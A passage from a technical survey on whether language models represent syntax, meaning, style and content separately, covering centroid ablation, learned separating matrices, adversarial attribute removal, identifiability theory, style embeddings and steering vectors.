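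They used AI models to write English statements of 6 to 10 words that followed fixed sequences of parts of speech, or templates. After discarding templates with fewer than five sentences, they had 2,098 sentences and 96 templates. They paired each sentence with a "syntax twin" that had the same template and an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was paired with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also gave each sentence a paraphrase with a different structure and translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They rejected paraphrases that reused too many of the original words.

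A template only approximates syntax. "She opened the box with a key" and "She opened the box with a lid" have the same parts of speech, but "with a key" describes the opening while "with a lid" describes the box. The researchers checked examples of every template and found that most corresponded to a single structure in practice.

They ran the sentences through DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. To get one vector per sentence, they either joined the hidden states of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves word order, or averaged them, which loses most of it.

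For each sentence Xᵢ, the syntax centroid Sᵢ is the average vector of other sentences with the same template. The semantic centroid Tᵢ is the average vector of its six translations, without the English original. The researchers removed syntax by projecting Sᵢ out of Xᵢ with the ablation formula given earlier, and removed meaning in the same way using Tᵢ. The direction removed depends on the sentence's template or meaning, whereas the number subspace in BERT was the same for every sentence.

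### Where syntax and meaning appear

To measure how similarly the model represents sentences and their paraphrases, Acevedo and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. Suppose the closest original sentence to the one about the traveller is about a hiker in a cabin. They would look at the paraphrases of both and ask how high the hiker ranks among the traveller's neighbours there. They did this for every sentence, then repeated it starting from the paraphrases. If the average ranks in the two directions are r₁ and r₂, and there are N sentences,

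similarity = 1 − (r₁ + r₂)/N

With 2,000 sentences and an average rank of 200 in both directions, the similarity is 0.8. If the two sets of neighbourhoods are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and the similarity is 0. The same formula measures syntactic similarity when twins replace paraphrases.

In DeepSeek-V3, syntactic similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer when the hidden states were joined end to end, and above 0.4 when they were averaged. Similarity between paraphrases, however, was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last. A plausible explanation is that the early layers still reflect the different words, the central layers combine them into a similar meaning, and the last layer prepares the output. Qwen2-7b, a smaller model, showed a similar pattern. But in Gemma3-12b, similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then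 dropped sharply, so the location of meaning varies between models.

Projecting out the syntax centroids greatly reduced the similarity between twins, and projecting out the semantic centroids did the same for paraphrases. Removing the centroid of an unrelated template or sentence generally reduced similarity less, which suggests that each centroid captures information specific to its own template or sentence.

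In the crossed tests, removing meaning left the similarity between syntactic twins almost unchanged, but removing syntax noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. By this measure, removing meaning affects syntax less than removing syntax affects meaning, so the tests show only half of a double dissociation.

### Two measures that disagree

Acevedo and colleagues also tested the altered vectors with two probes. The first was a linear classifier that predicted which of 96 templates a sentence used. The second ranked all the paraphrases by their similarity to a sentence, and succeeded if the correct one was in the top three. The table gives template accuracy, then paraphrase recall, at the best layer.

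| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.55 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.42 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| An unrelated semantic centroid | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.53 |
| An unrelated syntax centroid | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.54 |

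The double dissociation is complete here, since removing meaning harms only paraphrase recall and removing syntax harms only template accuracy. Removing syntax slightly improves recall, from 0.85 to 0.90, perhaps because a sentence no longer resembles unrelated paraphrases with a similar structure. Each figure comes from a single run, so the improvement could be partly chance, but recall rose in all three models.

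The researchers suggest that removing syntax damaged meaning on the neighbourhood measure because a syntax centroid may include information about where each noun stands relative to the verb, which is part of the meaning. The recall test might not detect this loss, because knowing the topic is enough to pick the paraphrase about a traveller and an inn out of well over a thousand mostly unrelated sentences. The neighbourhood measure also depends on how a sentence relates to all the others. Removing syntax shifts sentences with different templates in different directions, which could rearrange their neighbourhoods while leaving each sentence close to its own paraphrase.

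The calculations also differ. The researchers subtracted the average of all sentences from the sentence vectors and the centroids before running the probes, but they don't mention doing this for the neighbourhood measure. After the subtraction, the cosine similarity between a sentence's two centroids is only about 0.1, so removing one takes away 1 or 2 per cent of the other's squared length. Without the subtraction, both centroids contain whatever is common to all sentences and may overlap much more, so the damage to meaning could be partly a side effect of the method. The table uses the best layer, which may also hide damage, since most of the damage on the neighbourhood measure was in the central layers.

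The collapse in template accuracy is limited evidence, because the researchers trained the classifier on intact vectors and did not retrain it on the altered ones. A new classifier might find the template elsewhere in the vector. It could even use the alteration as a clue, because each altered vector is at right angles to the centroid of its own template. Meaning was much harder to remove. Recall in DeepSeek-V3 was still 0.66 without the semantic centroid, compared with about 0.002 for random guessing.

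Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40 per cent of each vector's squared length in the central layers. The rest may hold other kinds of information, or aspects of syntax and meaning that an average doesn't capture. The study covered only short English sentences and did not test whether removing a centroid changes the text a model writes.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

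Centroids are one way to look for separate subspaces. Saha and colleagues instead trained a matrix Q that rearranges the hidden state into three blocks, one for syntax, one for meaning and one for everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons. It succeeds if some neurons handle syntax and others handle meaning.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, but it preserves lengths and angles. It succeeds if the two subspaces are at right angles, even if every neuron contributes to both.
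- An invertible matrix can also stretch and slant the space, so it can separate subspaces that overlap at an angle. The researchers limited how unevenly it could stretch.

The content direction c = (1, 0) and the form direction f = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example are not at right angles, so no rotation can separate them, but an invertible matrix can. The matrix whose rows are the two readout vectors, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), turns the hidden state (4.2, 1.6) into (3, 2), the exact amounts of content and form. The three kinds of matrix are nested, since every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible.

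The researchers trained the matrices on 3,900 pairs of sentences from a collection of paraphrases. For each pair, an AI model wrote another sentence with the same grammatical structure and different words. Training used a contrastive objective, which rewards the matrix for placing a sentence close to its counterpart and far from others:

loss = −average of log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ)]

Here s⁺ is a sentence's similarity to its counterpart, the s⁻ values are its similarities to other sentences, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest of those sentences count. The counterpart is the paraphrase in the meaning block and the sentence with the same structure in the syntax block. The total loss is the sum of the two blocks' losses.

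They tested the result on 627 sentences from a different dataset. In the syntax test, one sentence with the same structure as the query was hidden among 70 paraphrases of the query. In the meaning test, one paraphrase was hidden among 70 sentences with the same structure. The selectivity score for syntax is

(success in the syntax block − success in the meaning block) / success in the syntax block

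and the score for meaning swaps the blocks. A score of 0 means that the two blocks do equally well, and a score of 1 means that the wrong block never succeeds. The score doesn't show how often the right block succeeds. Success rates of 80 and 5 per cent give 0.94, but so do rates of 16 and 1 per cent.

The table shows scores based on only the single nearest neighbour, with form first and content second. The last column is for an image model, where form means artistic style and content means the scene. The study's main text attributes its language table to GPT-2 XL, but the caption and appendix show that the figures are for Pythia 410M.

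| Matrix | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | GPT-2 XL | Swin-Base (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.01 |
| Orthogonal | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.75 / 0.14 |
| Invertible | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.31 |

The low scores for permutations show that few neurons specialise in either syntax or meaning. A rotation already separates syntax well in all three language models, so the syntax block needs little stretching. Stretching helps considerably with meaning in Pythia 160M and GPT-2 XL but not in Pythia 410M.

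For the images, the researchers repainted photographs in many artistic styles. With the invertible matrix, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16.1 times as often as those in the content block. Its neighbours in the content block shared its scene 5.3 times as often as those in the style block. Most other image models gave similar results, but style was hard to retrieve from any block in the ResNet family. Content scored lower than form in both the language models and Swin-Base, so the form block kept more information about content than the content block kept about form.

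A flexible enough matrix might create a separation that the model itself doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the style and scene labels of the images, and the selectivity disappeared. They also tried to separate the content of pictures of digits from the digit shown. This should be impossible because the picture determines the digit, and the method did fail. They did not run these controls on language models, but the language matrices worked on a dataset they were not trained on, which makes it less likely that they had memorised their training sentences.

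The language experiments also measured only which sentences lay close together in each block, not how the models behaved when a block was removed. The researchers did run that kind of test in another part of the study, on small recurrent networks trained to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Removing the motion subspace while the networks worked cut accuracy on motion from 87.2 to 50.8 per cent, about chance, and left accuracy on colour at 83.6 per cent. Removing the colour subspace showed the reverse pattern. Without a similar test on language models, the language results support separate subspaces, but not a double dissociation in what the models do.

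### Is a paraphrase a fair stand-in for meaning?

Both studies define meaning as what a sentence shares with its paraphrases or translations, but paraphrases often share words too. Saha and colleagues used a test sentence that defined a library as a place that keeps "a collection of books, documents and media", and one of its paraphrases was "The library venue stores books, documents, and media collections". A program that only counted shared words would match them. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their result for meaning less surprising than their result for syntax, where the matching sentences have few words in common.

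Shared words might also explain why the two studies' results differ in the early layers. Saha and colleagues found that the blocks stayed selective in every layer of GPT-2 XL, whereas Acevedo and colleagues found little similarity between paraphrases in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3. Acevedo and colleagues rejected paraphrases that shared too many words, which would make the remaining pairs harder to match before the model had combined the words into a meaning. The studies also used different models and measures, so this is only one possible explanation.

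A stricter test keeps the words and changes the meaning. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive paraphrase ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version with the roles reversed ("The author saved the lawyer"). People judged the paraphrase to be more similar to the original than the reversed sentence was. But in all four models they tested, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the hidden state of the original was closer to that of the reversed sentence than to that of the paraphrase.

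Word choice also affected the representations. The models represented "The lawyer saved the author" as more similar to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The attorney rescued the writer", which has the same structure and nearly the same meaning but different nouns and a different verb.

These comparisons used the whole hidden state, where a strong signal from syntax could hide a weaker one from meaning. The researchers therefore trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same roles, using twelve constructions so that no simple rule about word order would work. They found little evidence of role information in the hidden states, although some of BERT's attention heads captured it. The models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and larger ones may represent roles more clearly.

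### Do translations do better?

Translations avoid much of the problem of shared words, especially between unrelated languages such as English and Chinese. In DeepSeek-V3, English sentences were slightly more similar to their translations than to their English paraphrases, possibly because Acevedo and colleagues asked for loose paraphrases but faithful translations. However, comparing translations can reveal meaning only if a model represents the same content similarly in different languages.

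Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, tested this by changing what a model was translating. They used EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a method from Dumas and colleagues (2025). In one example, the model is asked to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers collect the hidden states for "mill" from prompts that translate it between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. They average these states and insert the result into the Estonian prompt. The model then writes "moulin", French for "mill". The inserted vector changes the concept but not the output language, so it must carry content that does not depend on a particular language.

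Across 256 pairs of concepts, the intervention worked about as well as, or better than, asking the model to translate the inserted concept normally for most language pairs. It worked early in training, though less well for languages with little training data. Reading the outputs showed that some apparent improvements had other causes. For example, the model sometimes copied the French word "coin", which means "corner", into English unchanged, and the intervention could stop it from doing so. The experiment shows that content can determine a model's output separately from language, but it shows this only for single nouns.

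*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that languages share representations. Earlier researchers had mostly found language-specific information in a model's first and last layers, and more shared content in between. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and computed the average hidden state for each language in Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98 per cent of sentences were closest to their own language's average. They concluded that language organises every layer more than content does.

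The two findings are compatible. Suppose each language adds its own fixed vector to every sentence, and content varies along other directions. Sentences would then cluster by language, but the Spanish neighbours of a Spanish sentence would still be translations of the English neighbours of its English version. Martins and Dunn's comparison would detect the clusters, while Acevedo and colleagues' neighbourhood measure would detect the shared content, because it looks for neighbours within one language at a time. A language average also contains little of any one sentence's content, so a sentence's closeness to that average shows that its language is easy to identify, not that shared content is missing.

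How many concepts a model shares between languages depends on its training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much more the learned concepts activated by English sentences and their Mandarin translations overlap than those activated by mismatched pairs. This excess was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, and higher in multilingual Llama and Qwen models. Comparing translations is therefore a poor way to identify meaning in a model that has seen little of the other language.

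Translations can also share grammar. The German translation of "We must carefully observe the rules" is "Wir müssen die Regeln sorgfältig beachten", which keeps the pronoun, the auxiliary verb and the plural object. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) used a structural probe to look for grammatical relations that a model represents in the same way across languages. If such relations exist, an average of translations will include some syntax. But removing that average in the centroid experiment did not change template accuracy, so any grammar it contained was not what distinguished the English templates.

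Swapping the subject and object of a sentence could test whether a "meaning" subspace contains more than the topic, because the swap keeps the topic but changes who did what to whom. Translations and paraphrases can't test this because they preserve both. If the subspace represents meaning in full, "The lawyer saved the author" should be closer there to "The author was saved by the lawyer" than to "The author saved the lawyer". Neither Acevedo and colleagues nor Saha and colleagues report this test, so the part of the hidden state they identify with meaning may mostly encode the topic.

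## Can a model learn a representation of style that carries no content?

The studies of syntax and meaning looked for separate subspaces in models not trained to have them. Other researchers have tried to train an encoder that turns a sentence into two vectors, a style code and a content code, and a decoder that turns any pair of codes back into text. Combining the content code of "hey how d'you do a boiled egg" with the style code of a solicitor's letter should give something like "I should be grateful for instructions on the boiling of an egg". This works reliably only if the decoder takes the style from the style code and the content from the content code.

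### Training against an adversary

In the late 2010s, the main method for separating style from content was adversarial training, according to *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018). An encoder turns a sentence into a content code, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from that code and a style label, such as "formal". A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the style from the content code, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. If the adversary does no better than guessing, the code should contain no style, and a user can change the style by changing the label.

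In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether an adversary's failure to detect an attribute means that the information is gone. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding the author's race. The race labels came from an earlier model that used the author's location and words, and they correspond to African-American and Standard American English. The hidden attribute was therefore largely dialect, which is a matter of form.

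Let h be the encoder, c the sentiment classifier, a the adversary, y the sentiment and r the race label, and let L measure prediction error. The adversary minimises L(a(h(x)), r), while the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − L(a(h(x)), r)

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary makes mistakes.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on tweets the encoder had never seen. Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5 per cent, so the method had removed only some of the information. Larger adversaries, stronger penalties and several adversaries at once helped, but none removed all of it.

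Subramanian and colleagues found a much wider gap when they tried to hide the sentiment of a text. Under the strongest penalty, the adversary's accuracy fell to 51.9 per cent, yet a new classifier recovered the sentiment 85.2 per cent of the time. Under a weaker penalty, the adversary scored 57.6 per cent and the new classifier 94.5 per cent, slightly more than the 93.8 per cent it scored without an adversary.

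A likely reason is that the encoder and the adversary change together, so the encoder can move the information to a place the current adversary does not use instead of deleting it. A new classifier can find the information more easily because the code no longer changes. The iterative projection that Elazar and colleagues later applied to BERT avoids this problem, at least for linear probes, by training a new probe after every deletion.

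### Rewriting without separation

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that a model can change a text's style without a style-free code. They dropped the adversary and used back-translation, a technique from machine translation. The model rewrites a negative review as a positive one, encodes its own rewrite, and learns to reconstruct the original review from that code and the label "negative". Because the original review is the target, nobody has to write matching pairs of reviews. The code may still contain the old sentiment, as long as the decoder learns to overwrite it. This model produced better text than the earlier systems.

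Other researchers got good results with different methods. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, deleted the phrases that marked the old attribute and fitted in phrases that marked the new one. Human judges found the output grammatical and appropriate for 22 per cent more inputs than with the best previous system. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Revision in Continuous Space*, adjusted a sentence's vector step by step until it had the desired attribute. By 2021, some researchers considered separation unnecessary as well as difficult, according to the survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*.

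This argument holds for rewriting, where a trace of the old style does no harm if the decoder overwrites it, but not for a classifier meant to ignore style, which may learn to use the trace.

Much of what these researchers called style was also content. In an example from Li and colleagues, "screen is just the right size" becomes "screen is too small", which reverses the reviewer's opinion. To change an author's apparent gender from male to female, Subramanian and colleagues' model rewrote "that beard makes you look like a Viking" as "that hair makes you look like a Mermaid". The model had learned whatever distinguished the two sets of labelled texts, including their topics.

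### Why unlabelled text is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can discover style and content by itself from a large collection of text without further assumptions. Suppose that two or more statistically independent factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), generate the data. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Data generated from z are indistinguishable from data generated from f(z), so a method given only the data cannot determine which factors are the true ones.

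Rotation gives the intuition. Let content c and style s be single numbers that follow independent bell curves with the same spread. If we plot the two numbers for every sentence, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

These new factors are also independent and have the same distribution as the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same sentences from u and v as the original decoder does from c and s. But changing u alone changes both content and style. The sentences contain no evidence about which pair of factors is right. The theorem also covers distributions that are not round, such as points spread evenly over a square. It assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption.

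The theorem allows a method to succeed when its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well.

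### What pairs can prove

Paired sentences can distinguish c from u in the rotation example. Suppose a learner receives two versions of each sentence, with the same content but different styles. Then c is the same in both versions, but u changes whenever s does. A code that stays constant across every such pair can depend only on content.

On this basis, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that an encoder g can isolate content by minimising

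average of |g(x) − g(x̃)|² − H(g(x))

Here x and x̃ are the two versions, and H is entropy, which measures how widely the codes spread out. With the first term alone, an encoder could satisfy it by giving every sentence the same code. The entropy term rewards differences between codes, and the first term allows only differences in content. The resulting code contains all of the content and nothing else, though possibly in a distorted form.

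The proof has several conditions:

- The two versions have exactly the same content.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can move freely around its current value.
- Content and style vary continuously, and essentially every combination of them can occur.
- A smooth, reversible function generates the data, so that different combinations never produce the same result.
- The code has as many dimensions as the content, and training finds the best possible solution with unlimited data.

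The theorem does not require content and style to be independent, but dependence affects how we should interpret a probe. In a simulation with five content variables and five style variables, the learned code always accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation in content. It accounted for no more than 7 per cent of the variation in style when all ten variables were independent. That figure rose to 37 per cent when the variables within each group were correlated, and to 80 per cent when style also depended partly on content. A classifier can therefore guess the style from a code for content, because the content is a clue to it. This might explain part of what Elazar and Goldberg's new classifiers recovered. The researchers balanced race against sentiment, but speakers of the two dialects may still have tweeted about different subjects.

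Text violates most of these conditions. It is discrete, since a sentence is either active or passive, although von Kügelgen and colleagues believe their results hold beyond continuous variables. Paraphrases preserve content only approximately. The process is also not always reversible, because different combinations of content and style can produce the same text. The reply "Fine." could be a contented answer in a clipped style or an irritated answer in a neutral one.

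The condition that every style variable must change matters most in practice, because "content" in the theorem means whatever the pairs leave unchanged. Language counts as content if every pair consists of two English sentences, and so does spelling if the paraphraser never alters it. Changing one variable can also change another. In tests on images, rotating a picture also moved the object in it. Similarly, a formal paraphrase is often longer than the original sentence.

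*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) gives a guarantee for text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text. It assumes that content and style are independent, and that no two combinations of them have the same embedding. Under these assumptions, a network separates content from style if it can rebuild every embedding exactly and gives texts with the same content the same content code, and texts with the same style the same style code. This requires a second kind of pair, with the same style but different content.

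### Holding the topic fixed

Treating style as independent of content is a strong assumption, because people may write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) addresses the problem this causes for style embeddings, which place texts close together if their styles are similar. Researchers often train these embeddings on authorship, assuming that two texts by one person share a style. But authors also return to the same subjects, so a model can identify a video-game fan's texts by their mentions of games instead of their punctuation.

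They trained on sets of three posts from the discussion site Reddit: an anchor, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else. The training objective was of the form

loss = max(0, d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero when the other author's post is farther from the anchor by at least the margin m. To control for topic, the researchers took the other author's post from the same conversation as the anchor, which made the topic a poor clue to authorship. For comparison, they trained other models with posts from the same Reddit community or chosen at random.

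Much of the accuracy of the model trained on random posts came from topic. It identified the same author's post 77 per cent of the time when the alternative was also random, but only 59 per cent when the alternative came from the same conversation. The model trained within conversations scored 70 and 68 per cent on the same two tests.

Wegmann and colleagues also devised a direct test of leakage. The model receives an anchor sentence and must choose which of two others is closer to it. One has the same style and unrelated content, and the other is a paraphrase in a different style. If the anchor is "hey how d'you do a boiled egg", the right choice might be "hey when's the next bus", and the wrong one "I should be grateful for instructions on the boiling of an egg". Choosing at random scores 0.5, and a model that always chooses by content scores 0.

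RoBERTa scored 0.05 without any training in style. Training raised the score to 0.24 with random posts, 0.32 with posts from the same community, and 0.42 with posts from the same conversation. Even the best model followed content more often than style.

A model can score low on this test and still represent style. On a version without the misleading paraphrase, untrained RoBERTa scored 0.80 and the best new model 0.71, so RoBERTa already represented style, but content influenced its distances more. A high score would show only that content is weaker than style, not that it is absent. Controlling for topic also leaves in some content that helps distinguish authors. If one message in a conversation contains "my husband" and another contains "my wife", they almost certainly have different authors, whatever their styles.

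### Writing the pairs to order

Authors sometimes discuss the same topic in several conversations, so the training data still mix style with content. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, instead had GPT-4 write pairs of near-paraphrases that differ in a single feature. They generated 100 pairs for each of 40 features, including formality, contractions and the active voice. Each training example has three sentences. The first two, the anchor and its match, share a feature but come from different pairs, so their content differs. The third lacks the feature, and in half the cases it is a paraphrase of the anchor.

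One version of their model used only these synthetic examples, and the other mixed them equally with Wegmann and colleagues' Reddit data. The table shows scores on the leakage test, where random guessing scores 0.5. "Numbers" refers to spellings such as "nb3r".

| Model | Formality | Complexity | Numbers | Contractions | Emoji | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no style training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
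| Wegmann and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance, mixed data | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, synthetic only | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The average for Wegmann and colleagues is lower than the 0.42 they reported because it weights all five features equally, whereas theirs covered four features and most of the test items concerned formality and complexity. Formality is the only feature on which any model beats chance. A contraction changes only a character or two, while the paraphrase shares nearly all its words with the anchor, so content easily outweighs style.

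### Newer comparisons

These two approaches are still among the best available. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. On 11 datasets that extend the leakage test, the synthetic version of StyleDistance scored 46.1 out of 100, the mixed version 44.2, and Wegmann and colleagues' embedding 32.3. Two versions of LUAR, an embedding trained to recognise authors with less strict control of topic, scored about 11, and most embeddings trained to capture meaning scored about 5. But StyleDistance's training data overlapped with two of the datasets, and without the overlapping data its lead over Wegmann and colleagues' embedding shrinks to about 2 points.

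GPT-2 XL, which had no training in style, scored 29.1 on the same test but did poorly on most of the benchmark's other tasks. A model may therefore gain points on this test by representing content weakly, even if it doesn't represent style well.

Authorship tests show more clearly why topic control matters. Jina Embeddings v3, a model trained for meaning, scored 88.8 on pairs of texts where topic helped to identify the author, but only 44.8 on pairs where it didn't. Chance is 50. Wegmann and colleagues' embedding scored 79.4 on the first kind of pair and 65.6 on the second, which was the best result on the second kind. StyleDistance was next, with 62.2.

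Training on style helped little with register. The basic version of RoBERTa had the highest score on the seven register datasets, at 42.5. StyleDistance scored 40.0 and Wegmann and colleagues' embedding 36.1, while the models trained for meaning scored between 34 and 38. Register may be hard to capture without content because it depends on the situation, which often determines the topic.

Results in languages other than English can depend on how the evaluation handles long texts. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) describes an embedding trained on 36 languages, with content words hidden at random to discourage reliance on topic. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' main comparison on languages other than English, it scored 48.9, while StyleDistance scored 58.4 even though it was trained on English. When they truncated long texts instead of averaging over their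 parts, the multilingual embedding came first on the datasets they retested.

### Separating roles from words

Researchers have also tried to separate the parts of content. In the experiment by Denning and colleagues, models represented "The lawyer saved the author" as closer to its reversal than to its passive paraphrase. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a sentence's meaning by features that each join a role to a word or type of word, such as "animal as agent" or "water as the thing acted on". The lawyer sentence would have the features "lawyer as agent" and "author as the one acted on". Its reversal would have neither, so a space organised by these features would separate the two sentences.

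Zhang works with autoencoders, which compress a sentence into a vector and rebuild the sentence from it. Sentences that share a feature form a cluster, and each sentence lies where its clusters intersect. Moving a vector from one cluster to another should change one part of the sentence, for example from "water" to "something", and leave the rest alone. Zhang also added a reversible network to sharpen the clusters, and they separated better when it was trained with role labels than without them. Another of Zhang's designs gives syntax and meaning separate spaces and encodes the syntax as a graph.

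This work concerns roles, words and syntax, and does not test whether content stays the same across styles. Many of its examples are short scientific explanations, which use a narrower range of language than ordinary requests. Still, labels helped, as one would expect from Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

### What the training pairs have to cover

Separating style from content requires examples that hold one fixed while the other varies. Learning a representation of content requires rewordings of the same message. Learning a representation of style requires texts on different topics in the same style, contrasted with texts on the same topic in other styles. Researchers also have to decide what counts as style. Patel and colleagues include sarcasm, although removing it from "Great idea" can reverse the meaning, and they acknowledge that sarcasm blurs into content.

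The examples also have to cover the right stylistic features, because a model that learns to separate one feature from content may not separate another. Patel and colleagues retrained their synthetic-only model without the features that appear in the leakage test, and its average score fell from 0.31 to 0.22, then to 0.18 when they also left out related features. Formality held up fairly well, falling from 0.73 to 0.67 and then 0.49, perhaps because it involves many smaller features that remained in the training data. The score for contractions fell from 0.22 to zero once the model had no examples of them.

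The same problem would affect a safeguard trained to ignore wording. If its training pairs include formal and casual versions of each request but no translations, it isn't trained to treat a translation as the same request.

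## Can a steering vector change style and leave content alone?

The style encoders in the previous section needed specially designed training pairs. Steering needs no new encoder. Researchers instead add a vector to the model's hidden states while it generates text. A formality vector should turn "give the egg six minutes, mate" into "One should boil the egg for six minutes" without changing the cooking time. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers build the vector.

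### Building a vector from two sets of texts

The usual method is the difference of means. Researchers collect one set of texts with the property they want, D₊, and another without it, D₋. They run both sets through the model and subtract the average hidden states:

v = (mean of h over D₊) − (mean of h over D₋)

Anything equally common in both sets cancels out, but anything more common in one of them stays in the vector.

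Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for formality and one for topic. Formal texts have a formality of 1 and casual texts −1, while texts about law have a topic value of 2 and recipes −2. If each set is half law and half recipes, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and v = (2, 0) changes only formality. But suppose that 80 per cent of the formal texts are about law and 80 per cent of the casual ones are recipes. The average topic of the formal set is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and that of the casual set is −1.2, so

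v = (1, 1.2) − (−1, −1.2) = (2, 2.4)

This "formality" vector changes topic more than formality. It moves a casual recipe from (−1, −2) to (1, 0.4), a formal text slightly closer to law than to cooking. The balanced vector would move it to (1, −2), a formal recipe.

Pairs of texts with the same content and different styles prevent this. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common version of the method, averages the differences over many pairs. When pairs are unavailable, researchers often subtract the average of the whole dataset from the average of the texts with the property, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This does not correct an imbalance of topic. If a share p of the texts has the property, the result is (1 − p) times the difference between the average of the texts with it and the average of those without it, so the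 vector is shorter but points in the same direction.

Even a steering vector built from balanced texts can affect content if the model's directions for form and content overlap. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) calls this geometric leakage. As with the two overlapping directions described earlier, the harm depends on how later layers read content, which researchers usually don't know.

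### Strength, layer and random controls

To steer a model, researchers replace a hidden state h at some layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. They often scale v to length 1 first, so that α alone sets the size of the change. A suitable strength for one model may be far too weak for another. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tried strengths from 1 to 8 in Llama models and from 10 to 80 in Qwen models, whose original vectors were much longer. The best layer also varied. Vectors for the output language worked best at the earliest of the four layers they tried, and a vector for short answers usually worked best at the second.

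A large enough change in any direction can disturb a model, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) makes this comparison for a vector that switches output from English to Chinese. At one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, the vector made 99.4 per cent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random vector. For the reverse switch, the language vector reduced the share of Chinese characters from its usual 89.0 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while a random vector left it at 86.6 per cent. The switch therefore depended on the direction of the change and not just its size.

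### Avoiding parallel texts

Parallel texts are expensive to produce, and their content rarely matches exactly. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) calls the differences in meaning that therefore enter a style vector "content pollution". To avoid this, it compares two versions of a model on the same text instead of comparing two texts.

They first train a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights, on formal texts, and another on informal texts that need not cover the same subjects. A contrastive training objective groups the texts by style. For each formal text d, they then compute

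Δ(d) = activations of the adapted model on d − activations of the original model on d

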